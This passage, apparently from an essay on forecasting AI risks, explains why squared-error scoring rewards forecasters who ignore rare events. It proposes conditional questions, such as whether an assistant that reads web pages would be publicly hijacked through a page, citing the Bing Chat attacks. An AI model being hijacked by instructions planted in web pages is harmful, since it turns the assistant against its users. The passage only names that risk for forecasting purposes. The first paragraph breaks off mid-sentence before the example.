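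Rare events make scoring difficult even when forecasters give exact probabilities. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, so that one happens every 50 years on average. Until it does, a forecaster who correctly says 2% will have a worse record than one who says 0%. A common method of scoring adds up the squared errors, with lower totals being better. After 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, the totals are

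Suppose two forecasters each consider 50 possible attacks, and only one of the attacks happens. The forecaster who gives every attack a 2% chance has a total squared error of 49 × 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.98. The forecaster who gives every attack a 0% chance has a total squared error of 49 × 0² + 1² = 1.

If a catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, the better forecaster looks slightly worse for the first 49 years and barely better afterward. Lists of threats are hard to judge for the same reason. Only a few new kinds of attack become important in a decade, so luck could easily decide which of two lists looks better.

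Conditional questions would give quicker feedback. In 2021, the channel exercise could have produced the question "If a company releases an assistant that reads web pages, will somebody publicly hijack it through a page within six months?" Forecasters could have given a probability, and the attacks on Bing Chat in early 2023 would have settled it. They would not have needed to predict when the product would arrive, and developers would have had the warning before they released it. Somebody still has to think of the question, but a list of channels makes that more likely. A developer could also try the attack on a prototype and learn the answer before the public did.
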